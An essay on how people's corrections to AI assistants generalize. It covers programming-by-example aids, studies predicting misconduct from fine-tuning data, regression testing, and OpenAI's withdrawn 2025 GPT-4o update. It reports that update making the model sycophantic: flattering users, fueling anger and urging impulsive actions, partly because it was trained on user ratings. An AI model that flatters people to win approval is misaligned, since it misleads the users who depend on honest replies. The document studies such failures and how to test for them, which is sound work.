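To predict an effect like that, a reader needs to know what associations the model learned in training. The property manager sees three short emails without an apology and thinks of them as brief. A model trained on many business letters might associate them with companies that expect to be sued. Nobody has shown that three such emails would have this effect, but if they did, she would need to know about those letters to predict it.

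The most encouraging result in Ye and colleagues' study is that the researchers were more accurate when they said they were more confident. They also labeled most of their answers "educated guesses", so they seemed to know that the task was hard for them. People who know they are guessing can test the model before relying on it.

### Could a model make the prediction instead?

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are a reason to ask a model to read the data, but it did much worse in a test from September 2026. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions of the form "if we fine-tune this model on this dataset, will it become more deceptive?", covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misconduct. They found the answers by fine-tuning the models and giving them multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned. An increase in misaligned answers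 counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than what harmless training caused in the same model.

One measure of the forecasts was how well they ranked the cases. This score, called AUROC, is the probability that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen case where the misconduct increased as riskier than one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. In a version with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

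Chen and colleagues also asked models to predict how training would change them, in case they had some inside knowledge. The models scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. They were weaker than the other forecasters, so their score may reflect weak general forecasting more than a lack of self-knowledge.

GPT-5.6 Sol did well in Ye and colleagues' study but badly in Chen and colleagues'. The studies used different datasets and behaviors, but the difference in their questions probably matters too. Ye and colleagues told the model that the data had a side effect and asked it to pick which one from a list. Chen and colleagues named a side effect and asked whether it would occur. Usually it didn't; in their main test, misconduct increased in only about 22% of cases. Picking the most likely item from a list is easier than predicting whether anything will happen at all. The property manager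 has the harder task, since nobody tells her that her corrections have a side effect.

Chen and colleagues did better with a forecaster that combined four numbers:

- how often this kind of misconduct had increased in earlier training runs
- how consistently the data pushed toward it, according to a model that had searched the dataset
- how strongly the data pushed toward whichever kind of misconduct it encouraged most
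- how often the model chose the misaligned answer before training.

They fitted the forecaster's weights on results from weaker models and tested it on stronger models and new datasets. Its ranking score was 0.80, and it was right 69.7% of the time when half the cases were "yes". It relied almost entirely on one of its two readings of the data, the one about misconduct in general. It may therefore be better at recognizing a risky dataset than at predicting what will go wrong.

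Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as good at ranking riskier datasets above safer ones, with a score of 0.785, but its probabilities were poor. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so lower is better. Since 22% of cases were "yes", forecasting 22% every time would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The fitted forecaster scored 0.134, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206, which is worse than the constant forecast.

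Even with the better forecaster, a developer would have a lot of checking to do. Suppose 22 of 100 planned training runs would cause a given kind of misconduct, and the forecaster is right about 70% of the time on both the harmful runs and the harmless ones. It would flag 15 of the harmful runs and miss 7, but it would also flag 23 of the 78 harmless runs, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. The warnings could still help the developer decide which runs to test most thoroughly, but the unflagged runs would need tests too.

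It also covers only misconduct that someone thought to list. The list includes deception and flattery, but not leaving out a question about a leak.

### From researchers to property managers

None of these studies tested how well non-experts predict the side effects of their own corrections. The home-automation studies used rules, Vafa and colleagues' survey was about a model that didn't change, and the people who read training data were machine-learning researchers looking at data others had produced.

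Experts barely beat guessing, and non-experts would probably do worse on the same datasets. Experience with tenants wouldn't help anyone predict that fine-tuning on a set of everyday questions will make a model act distressed, and most non-experts have never heard that fine-tuning can have such effects.

She may be better placed to foresee the side effects of her own corrections, because she knows what she deleted and why, and what a plumber needs to be told. If someone asked her what else might disappear from shorter replies, she might well think of the question about the leak. People without any training could probably guess some common side effects too, such as a terser assistant volunteering less, which Ong and colleagues found when they steered models. The researchers in Ye and colleagues' study were given datasets from a collection designed to exclude such easy guesses.

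But knowing the purpose of a correction can also narrow a person's attention. The developers of Tülu 3 were thinking about false claims, so they could easily overlook that none of their questions about inventors had a true premise. The manager will likewise be thinking mostly about length.

It is also unclear whether non-experts would know when they were guessing, as the researchers did. In earlier studies, many of the people who refined prompts for labeling tweets, or taught a robot to recognize angry faces, seemed to overestimate how well they were doing. This gives some reason for doubt, but the studies measured how people judged their own teaching and didn't ask them for predictions.

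Researchers could test this directly by asking a hundred property managers to rewrite a few replies each, predict what else will change and say how sure they are. They could then fine-tune a model on the rewrites and compare its replies to new emails with those of the original model. They would need a stronger baseline than random guessing, because someone who predicted "it will ask fewer questions" every time might do very well.

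## Which aids help people notice and repair a wrong generalization?

People who can't predict what a correction will change may still recognize a mistake when they see it. The property manager probably wouldn't predict that shorter drafts will leave out the question of which room a leak is in, but she might well notice if she saw an old draft and a new one side by side. Since the 1990s, researchers have built aids that show users a case that reveals the mistake, or let them say more precisely what is wrong. Most were designed for ambiguous examples, and it is less clear how much they help with side effects.

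### Saying "stop" and pointing

Gamut, a system for building games by demonstration, had a "Do Something" button for teaching a new behavior and a "Stop That" button for objecting to something the game had just done. Each objection is a negative example, like the comments the moderator keeps, so it can eliminate a rule that is too broad. When the game does something wrong, it produces a case that reveals the faulty rule, so the user doesn't have to think of one.

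An objection doesn't show what was wrong, so Gamut also lets the user highlight the objects that mattered. McDaniel calls this a focus hint in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*. For example, a picture of a spaceship doesn't show its speed or direction, so the user draws an arrow from it, moves the ship to the arrow's tip and highlights the arrow's original position. Gamut can then concentrate on rules that connect the ship to the arrow.

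A hint like this can replace several examples. The moderator's filter starts with eight possible rules. If she highlights the insult in a removed comment, and the filter then drops every rule that depends on anything else, only "remove insults" and "remove everything" are left. A single kept comment then rules out "remove everything".

Another option is to list the possible rules and let the user choose. McDaniel thinks this works fairly well when each rule fits in a short phrase, but that people can't choose reliably when the difference between the rules is nested several layers deep in a program.

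The user can only highlight something she can see and knows is relevant, though. According to McDaniel, people often don't realize that the behavior they want depends on something in their heads. Turvy's users rarely pointed at anything except the text they were about to edit. The manager deletes apologies because of her lawyer's warning, which isn't in any of the emails. She would have to add it herself, perhaps with a note saying "never admit fault", just as Gamut's user added the arrow. Gamut didn't display the program it had inferred, so people had to find any remaining mistakes by playing the game.

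### Browsing rules or answering questions

When Microsoft added Flash Fill to Excel, Excel textbook author John Walkenbach warned of "exceptions that you don't notice unless you examine the results very carefully". *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) quotes this warning and tests two ways to find such exceptions.

The FlashProg system extracts data from text files. The user highlights a few items, such as the authors in a bibliography, and the system looks for programs that fit these examples. As many as 10³⁰ programs can fit. One aid lets the user browse them. FlashProg paraphrases the most likely program in English, and clicking on part of the paraphrase brings up the five best alternatives for that part.

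With the other aid, FlashProg asks the user questions. It compares its top program with up to ten alternatives on the rest of the file, finds a place where their results differ, and asks which result is right. For instance, it might ask whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. The user's answer becomes another example.

This helps because the moderator couldn't pick the most informative comment without knowing which rules remained, whereas the filter can keep track of them. Her first two removed comments left four rules: remove everything, remove insults, remove profanity, and remove only comments with both. If the four are equally likely, asking about a comment that only mentions politics provides 0.81 bits of information on average, because three of the rules would keep it. Asking about an insult without profanity provides a full bit, because two rules would remove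 it and two would keep it. Asking next about profanity without an insult then leaves one rule.

The best question is much harder to find with realistic programs. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) show in *Information-theoretic User Interaction* that finding it is hard in general, and instead use information theory to choose questions greedily.

Even the best questions can't reveal that the moderator's rule isn't on the filter's list. If she wants to remove any comment with an insult or profanity, truthful answers to both questions again leave only the rule "remove everything".

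Mayer and colleagues tested FlashProg with 29 people, who each extracted data from three files, using the basic interface for one, the browsing aid for another and the questions for the third. The researchers checked 6 to 13 tricky values per file. People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic interface (*p* = 0.01), in about the same time.

The evidence for browsing was weaker (*p* = 0.06). Browsing also seems unlikely to have reduced errors, since only 13 of the 29 people used the program view, and nine of them didn't report using its list of alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people may just have looked at the screen more carefully when the view was there. By contrast, 27 people used the questions. Fifteen rated the questions more useful than browsing, and four thought the opposite.

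Only one of the 29 had no programming experience, and more than 50 others started the study but didn't finish. The questions also came from the user's own file, so they couldn't cover awkward cases missing from the file. Participants seemed to understand this. They were somewhat more confident in their results when they had answered questions, but no more willing to trust the program on other files.

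How a system asks the question probably matters too. Peridot asked users to confirm each guess, and they tended to say yes every time because they assumed the computer knew what it was doing. FlashProg showed users different results to choose from, so they couldn't simply agree.

### Rejecting part of a program

A program that a system proposes is sometimes partly right, but a new example can only rule it out as a whole. In *Programming Not Only by Example*, Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) let programmers mark parts of a proposed program to keep or remove.

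In one of their examples, the user wants the most common pair of letters in a string. In the user's first example, that pair is also the string's last two letters, so the system proposes a program that takes the last two letters. The user could correct this by inventing a string whose most common pair is in the middle, but it is easier to forbid the step that takes the last two letters. The system also displays the value each step produces to help users judge the step.

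The researchers randomly assigned 32 developers to give feedback with examples only, marked parts only, or both. Each worked on up to three tasks.

| | Examples only | Marked parts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per round, histogram task | 132 seconds | 60 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Median number of rounds, histogram task | 2 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Correct programs among those accepted, all tasks | 28 of 32 | 18 of 24 | 24 of 29 |

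Marking parts of the program was faster per round, but people needed more rounds, and the total time didn't improve significantly on any task. When people couldn't give examples, the programs they accepted were also somewhat less likely to be correct. Peleg and colleagues think this is because each new example also tests the program. People who couldn't add examples saw the program's steps on only the one example they started with.

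People with access to both methods preferred marking parts, and gave examples for only about a third of their feedback. Marking parts was also faster, but on its own it wasn't more accurate than giving examples.

Marking parts of a program let people rule out unnecessary steps that never affect the output, which no example can do. On two of the tasks, most or all of the people limited to examples accepted a program with such steps. One participant complained that the system kept using a particular step "no matter what I do".

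Everyone in this study could program, and the developers marked the rule itself. The manager does something similar when she deletes one sentence of a draft and keeps the rest, but she is marking a single result, so the assistant still has to infer why she deleted it.

### Marking the example

*Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples* (Zhang, Lowmanstone et al., 2020) argues that people would rather explain their own examples than study a program somebody else wrote. The paper's system generates regular expressions, which are text patterns. Suppose a user wants to accept phone numbers that may begin with a plus sign. She types "+91" as an example, marks the plus sign as literal and marks the digits as standing for any digits. Without these marks, the system might learn to accept only numbers containing a 9 and a 1.

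Kate could have used such a mark when she taught Turvy to make headings. By marking "88" as "any digits", she would have told the system not to type "88" every time, although it would still have had to work out that the digits came from the year.

The system also generates new strings for the user to check. Some are similar to her examples, and others are corner cases that follow less obvious paths through the pattern. The system groups the strings by how the candidate patterns treat them, so she can see what a pattern does without reading it. If the pattern accepts a string it should reject, she can add that string to her examples.

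Twelve computer science students each did one task with these two aids and another without them. In both conditions they could write counterexamples and mark parts of the pattern, as in Peleg and colleagues' system.

| | With marked examples and generated strings | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Found a correct pattern | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Average number of rounds | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Average time, with a 15-minute limit | 7.3 minutes | 12.5 minutes |

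This is a very large difference, and some of the participants already knew regular expressions quite well. Without the aids, seven of the twelve found it hard to decide which parts of a pattern to keep or exclude, because they didn't yet know what the right pattern looked like. Some marked the wrong part and misdirected the system.

But everyone who had one of the aids also had the other, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible. Participants used both heavily. All twelve liked marking their examples, and seven reused generated strings as counterexamples. Four liked the generated strings but found it hard to tell which ones to look at first.

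With the marks, a user can only specify "exactly this" or "anything of this kind", and can't easily express a condition on length, such as "between 10 and 14 digits". If the user gives contradictory examples, the system reports that it can't find a pattern but doesn't show which example is causing the problem. Zhang and colleagues list both as limitations.

### Showing where two versions differ

A user who changes a rule may want to know what else the change affects. In *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present displays that compare a set of home automation rules with one or more modified versions, so that the user can pick the version that does what she wants.

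Users need to compare how two versions of a rule behave as well as how they are worded, because a small change in wording can have a large effect, and two rules that look quite different can behave identically. Suppose a user changes "when it starts raining, close the windows" to "when it starts raining while nobody is home, close the windows". A text comparison would highlight "while nobody is home", whereas a comparison of outcomes would show that if it starts raining while she is at home, the old rule closes the windows and the new one leaves them open.

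The researchers find such differences in outcomes using formal methods, which work out a program's behavior mathematically. They can also compare general properties. In the windows example, "the windows close whenever it starts raining" is true of the old rule and false of the new one.

This approach is valuable because users don't have to guess where to look. With ten yes/no conditions, such as whether it is dark or a door is open, there are 1,024 possible situations. Few people would check them all, but software can search them and show only those where the versions differ. The user still has to read the list and decide which differences she objects to, because the software can't determine that.

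The method also depends on having rules that software can analyze. A language model's behavior isn't written down in that form, so software can only test the model on a sample of emails and compare its responses. Because the model may word the same reply differently each time, a word-for-word comparison would flag nearly every draft.

### Editing the explanation

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes explanatory debugging, in which the system explains how it made each prediction and the user corrects the system by changing the explanation. In the paper's experiment, this increased participants' understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system.

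Suppose a simple email filter adds up a weight for each word and marks the message as urgent if the total is above zero. It flags "the hallway smells of fresh paint" and shows the weights it used, which are +2.0 for "smells", +0.3 for "hallway" and −0.5 for "paint", a total of +1.8. The manager thinks paint is hardly ever an emergency, so she changes that word's weight to −3.0. The total drops to −0.7, and the filter marks the message as routine.

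She has fixed this message with one edit, without finding and labeling more emails about paint. But the new weight applies to every email. A tenant might write that "the paint on the radiator is smoking", where "smoking" has a weight of +2.5 and the words other than "paint" have none. The total for that email used to be +2.0 and is now −0.5, so the filter will treat a possible fire as routine.

An editable explanation makes it easier to see why the system made a mistake and to repair it, but the repair can also overgeneralize. This kind of explanation works best in a system as simple as this one, where it describes the whole calculation.

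### Changing one thing at a time

A system can also limit how much it learns from one correction. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to a robot that people teach by pushing it while it works.

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup too high above a table, and someone pushes it down. The push also tilts the cup a little, which the person didn't intend. In a simple version of the method, the robot compares its path before and after the push. If height changed by 0.6 and tilt by 0.2 on a common scale, a robot that learns from everything will adjust both preferences,

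*w* ← *w* + α(0.6, 0.2),

where *w* holds the strength of each preference and α sets how quickly the robot learns. A robot that updates one feature at a time changes only the largest component,

*w* ← *w* + α(0.6, 0).

It learns to carry the cup lower, but the push doesn't teach it that tilting is fine.

In the user study, people taught the robot better this way, especially when a task required changes to several features. However, someone who wants to change both height and tilt has to make separate corrections. This simple version also learns the wrong lesson if the accidental change is larger than the intended one.

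Snippy, a tool for Python programmers, limits a correction to one line of code. It shows the values each line produces, and the programmer can type in the value she wants instead. If a line should turn "Augusta Ada King" into "A.A.K", she types "A.A.K", and Snippy writes only that line. Ferdowsifard, Ordookhanians and colleagues (2020), in *Small-Step Live Programming by Example*, tested it with 13 programmers and found that it helped them solve harder problems faster. However, the participants often misjudged what Snippy could do, which made it harder to use well.

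These limits work only as well as the parts can be separated. The robot's height and tilt are separate numbers, but a language model has no separate weight for brevity. Activation steering comes closest to providing one, but Ong and colleagues found that it has many side effects. The manager can ask for shorter replies that still include every question the assistant would normally ask, but the model may not follow that instruction.

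### Language models that ask first

A language model can ask questions in ordinary words, without a version space or a special interface, but it is hard to train one to ask only when the answer is worth interrupting the user. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to train a model to do this.

A language model removed some of the details from precisely worded tasks. The simulated user had the original wording and could answer questions about it. During training, the agent earned a reward for completing the task and a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require real work, such as reading through code. Another part of the reward depended on whether it followed the user's preferences, such as when to ask questions.

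On vague requests to find the code behind a software problem, this training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 56.3. Training it only to complete the task worked just as well, with a score of 56.8. The rewards for good questions mainly reduced the burden on the user. With the full set of rewards, 76% of sessions took little effort, compared with 42% with the task reward alone.

The researchers then had 33 people with programming experience work with three models in 300 sessions. The trained model asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other models, and people said the number of questions was about right 79% of the time. They gave it an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training.

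The trained model solved only 71% of the problems, compared with 70% before training. GPT-5 solved 85% and scored 3.79, although people often said it asked too few questions. The trained model also asked more questions that took a lot of effort to answer. Some participants found its questions generic, or said it repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail.

These participants could see the full problem description and the correct solution while they answered. An ordinary user who leaves out a detail may not have it at hand, or may never have thought about it. The experiment therefore probably understates how hard it is for ordinary users to answer.

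Suppose each question takes the manager 15 seconds to answer, and one answer in twenty changes the draft. She then spends five minutes on questions for every bad draft she avoids. That is worthwhile if the draft would have gone to someone with a gas leak, but not if its only fault was an unwanted apology she could have deleted in a few seconds. She will want questions about unusual or serious cases, but the assistant has to recognize those cases before it can ask about them.

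An assistant could ask fewer questions by remembering earlier answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of this with 600 simulated coding sessions in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*. For example, when a user asks to "normalize" some data, there are two common methods, and the assistant may be able to tell from past sessions which one the user means. Ideally, it asks only if those sessions don't make this clear.

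In this test, each simulated user keeps the same habit in every new task. Real people are less consistent, as shown by the experts who labeled the same web pages twice. The assistant can also apply a remembered answer too broadly. If the manager once said "keep it short" about a parking question, the assistant might apply that preference to a flood without asking her, because it already has an answer stored.

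### Does a restated rule predict the behavior?

The assistant can also put what it has learned into words. After three rewrites it might write, "Keep replies to two sentences and don't apologize." If the manager wanted only routine replies to be short, she can see at once that the sentence is too broad. This check takes little effort and can catch an ambiguity before the assistant sends anything.

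How much a user can rely on the assistant's one-sentence summary of what it learned from her rewrites depends on where the lesson is stored. If the assistant saves the sentence and reads it before each draft, editing the sentence changes the instructions it works from. Likewise, editing CoScripter's scripts or ALLOY's diagrams changes what those systems work from. But if her rewrites are in the prompt as examples, the sentence is only the model's description of what it might do with them. If developers have fine-tuned the model on the rewrites, no sentence can reliably describe everything that changed.

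Even a rule given to the model doesn't reliably predict what the model will do. In Si and colleagues' experiment, a version of GPT-3 often failed to follow an instruction about which feature to use, and according to OpenAI's own figures, ChatGPT still fails to satisfy some of its users' preferences. A fluent description may make people more confident without helping them predict the behavior.

One way to check a restated rule is to give it, without the examples, to a fresh copy of the model, and then have the copy and the assistant that saw the manager's rewrites answer the same email. If the email is about a gas leak, and the copy writes a long reply while the assistant writes two cheerful sentences, the rule leaves out something the assistant learned. If the two replies agree, the rule is probably a fair summary for emails of that kind.

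Generated borderline cases avoid some of this uncertainty because they test behavior directly. A language model could invent a gas leak, a flooded kitchen and a complaint about a previous reply, and the manager could read the assistant's draft for each. She wouldn't have to think of the cases herself, and people are often better at recognizing a bad result than describing a good rule.

Zhang and colleagues' software could work systematically through the structure of a pattern, but tenants' emails have no such structure. The model has to guess which cases are worth trying, and it may miss the same problems as the assistant. If neither has learned that an apology can be a legal problem, the model may not write a case about a collapsed ceiling.

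### Which aid suits which failure?

A distinguishing question works best for ambiguity because it asks the user about a case where the remaining rules disagree. Users who know what matters can resolve the same ambiguity sooner by marking an example or pointing to a relevant object. People can find overgeneralization only by looking at cases beyond the original examples, so generated cases help more than rereading the manager's three rewrites.

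| Aid | Failure it is best at exposing | What it needs from the user | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop That" and focus hints | Overgeneralization that has already happened | Noticing the mistake and knowing its cause | Mistakes she hasn't seen |
| Distinguishing questions | Ambiguity | Time, and an answer she is sure of | Rules missing from the list |
| Marking parts of a program | Unwanted steps | Reading the program | Errors on cases she hasn't tested |
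| Marking parts of an example | Ambiguity about details | Knowing which details matter | Conditions the marks can't express |
| Generated cases | Overgeneralization | Judging each result | Cases the generator doesn't think of |
| Difference displays | Side effects of changing a rule | Deciding which differences matter | Anything outside the model of the rules |
| Editable explanations | The wrong reason for a prediction | Understanding the explanation | Other cases that the edit affects |
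| Restated rules | A rule that is too broad or too narrow | Reading closely | Behavior the sentence doesn't describe |

Updating one feature at a time isn't in the table because it prevents some side effects without exposing any.

Most of these aids focus on the behavior the user corrected. The manager corrected length, so the system considers competing rules about length and asks questions to tell them apart, such as "Should urgent replies be short too?" She could answer many useful questions like this without learning that the drafts no longer ask which room the leak is in. The model dropped that question because of how it learned the rule, and none of the rules the system is considering covers it.

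Zhao and colleagues' displays can reveal a difference that nobody suspected, because software can search every situation the rules describe. With a language model, someone has to choose which emails to use and which aspects of each draft to compare. Comparing the old and new drafts for 20 emails on all 67 behaviors that Ong and colleagues measured would require the manager to make 1,340 comparisons. Even then, the 67 behaviors might not include asking which room the leak is in.

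## How far should a non-expert's correction reach, and how should it be tested?

How much testing a correction needs depends mostly on who its mistakes will harm and how quickly someone can withdraw it. The property manager doesn't need to make 1,340 comparisons to check a few shortened emails if she reads every draft before sending it. But a company that trains a model for millions of people on rewrites like hers should do at least that much checking.

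### Four places a correction can apply

| Where it applies | Who bears a mistake | Who is likely to notice | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The user and whoever receives the result | The user, if she reads it | Correct it again or start a new conversation |
| One person's assistant | The same people, repeatedly | The user, perhaps weeks later | Delete the memory or skill, and check for copies |
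| One organization's tool | Colleagues and customers who never saw the correction | Whoever gets an unusual case | Restore the earlier version for everyone who uses it |
| A model everyone uses | Its users and the people they deal with | Users who complain, or the developer if it measures the right thing | Return to an earlier version of the model |

Turning a correction from one conversation into a lasting preference is a bigger step than it looks. During the conversation, the manager can still see the email she was correcting. A month later, the assistant may apply the same correction to a flood, and she may not remember making it.

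OpenAI now wants its models to avoid taking that step on their own. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the company's new guidance is that a model shouldn't treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. This seems like the right default, because a lesson that is too narrow usually means the user has to correct the model again, while one that is too broad can affect people who never see it.

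In an organization, the person who encounters the mistake often isn't the one who could recognize it. A colleague who installs the insurance clerk's skill may assume an odd step is company policy. Sheepdog's administrators had a similar worry about the procedures they sent to clients.

Even the narrowest correction can affect people who had no say in it. When a tenant smells gas, the response she gets may depend on what the manager taught the AI assistant, and deleting that lesson afterward won't undo an email that has already been sent.

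### An acceptance procedure, step by step

Suppose the manager's company has twenty property managers and wants to use her corrections for all of them. It could take the following steps, which combine aids that researchers have mostly tested one at a time.

She corrects five replies. She shortens the three that answer routine requests. In the other two, about a gas leak and a flood, she adds an emergency number and leaves the rest long. Those two corrections rule out "shorten every reply" as the rule she is following.

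The assistant restates the rule as "Keep routine replies to two sentences and don't apologize in them. Give full instructions in emergencies." She sees that this bans apologies only in routine replies. Her lawyer's warning matters most in emergencies such as a fallen ceiling, so she changes the rule to forbid admitting fault in any reply.

**She judges borderline cases.** The assistant invents ten emails that its rule doesn't clearly settle, such as one from a tenant whose heating has failed. She would call this an emergency in January but not in July. That refines her standard, so she also needs to check that her five corrections still fit it. Writing down what each reply should contain before she reads the draft would help keep the model's answer from influencing hers.

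The company runs a regression test, which uses a fixed set of cases to check what else a change affected. It has the old and new versions each answer the same 300 emails from past correspondence. Someone other than the manager should draw up the list of things to check, because she has been thinking about length and apologies and may miss other changes. Steering experiments have found many links between behaviors, so the list should include some behaviors that seem unrelated to the correction.

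Suppose 40 of the emails report a leak without naming the room. The old version includes a question about the room in 34 of its replies, and the new version in only 22. The new version drops the question from twelve replies and adds it to none. If changes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all twelve going in the same direction would be 2 × (½)¹², or 1 in 2,048, so the company can be fairly sure it has found a side effect. It adds "always ask for missing details" to the rule and tests again.

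The company releases the change to only two managers, who use it for two weeks and read every draft before they send it. It keeps the old version so that either manager can switch back. The company should also decide in advance what results would make it stop, because after two weeks of work people will be tempted to excuse bad ones.

Judging 300 replies at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours. That would be too much for one person's assistant, where reading the drafts is the test, but it is little time for a tool that twenty people will use every day.

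### What can 300 clean tests establish?

Suppose all 300 replies pass. If each reply has a probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.0099, or about 1%. In general, *n* tests without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. The "95%" means that a tool with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

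| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. If the twenty managers together send 1,000 replies a week, a 1% failure rate means ten bad replies a week, which they might well catch by reading. At a million conversations, the same result is compatible with 10,000 failures, and nobody will read all the conversations to find them. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

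The bound applies only to the kinds of cases the company sampled, in the same proportions. If one email in 200 is an emergency, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. A tool that mishandled every emergency could then pass without a single failure. The bound would still be correct, because the tool would fail on only 0.5% of all emails.

To get a 1% bound for emergencies, the company needs 300 emergency emails. It would have to draw about 60,000 emails at random to collect that many, so it should search its records for them or write some. The borderline cases that the assistant invents help find mistakes, but they aren't a random sample, so the company can't use them to estimate the failure rate on real emails precisely.

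The cases also have to be independent. If the company makes 300 emails by rewording ten originals, they may provide little more information than ten tests would, and the bound for ten tests is about 26%.

Testing several versions of the rule also weakens the result. Suppose the company tries 14 versions, and each actually fails 1% of the time. Even with a new set of 300 emails for each version, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. If the company reuses the same emails while fixing whatever failed, the final version will be fitted to those emails and the bound no longer holds. The company should keep a separate set of emails for the final test.

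A narrow release has a similar limit. The company needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance that a one-in-a-thousand failure occurs at least once. If only one person in 50 who sees such a failure reports it, the company needs about 150,000 conversations for the same chance of receiving a report.

### When user ratings made a model flatter people

OpenAI tests its models far more than a property company could, and it still released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that it had to withdraw within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model had become noticeably more eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

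User ratings were probably part of the cause. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them using several reward signals, and trains the model to write more replies like the high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings likely amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

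For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Users can produce this result without asking for a flattering model, just by liking one reply a little more than another.

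But the update also included new ways of using memory and fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. The company didn't publish an experiment separating their effects, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a comparison between two versions) seemed to like it. The launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

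The A/B test was a poor check for this problem. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably do well on the test.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. It monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday had decided something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had been fully deployed for about three days in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went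 wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread complaints.

In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would announce even subtle updates.

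These changes address what went wrong, particularly the decision to give good numbers more weight than the testers' doubts. But a sycophancy test can detect only sycophancy, and the next unwanted habit may be one nobody has thought to measure.

### Can the public's conflicting corrections be combined?

Thumbs-up ratings combine people's judgments without showing what any of them wanted. Other projects have asked people more directly. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 US adults propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, leaving 275 statements with 38,252 votes.

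Under a simple majority rule, a large group could outvote a smaller one on everything. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues used software that sorted people into two opinion groups based on their votes. They then scored each statement by multiplying its level of agreement in one group by its level in the other. Suppose 95% of a group of 700 agree with a statement but only 20% of a group of 300 do. Overall support is 72.5%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The effective cutoff was 0.723, which a statement would reach with about 85% agreement in each group.

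Huang and colleagues turned the public's winning statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They trained one model on this list and another, in the same way, on principles that Anthropic had written. The two lists overlapped by about half. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two models did about equally well on language and math. This suggests that developers can use public input without making a model less capable. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed the public's principles, so the results don't show that it did.

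Conflicts between principles were harder to handle. People can easily agree that an assistant should be honest and kind, but disagree about what it should tell someone who sings badly. Huang and colleagues included each principle separately and left the trade-offs to the model.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the scores gives each opinion group something close to a veto, but only if the software identifies it as a group. If a 5% minority unanimously opposes a statement that everyone else supports, the statement can still pass easily when that minority is spread across the two groups.

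For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

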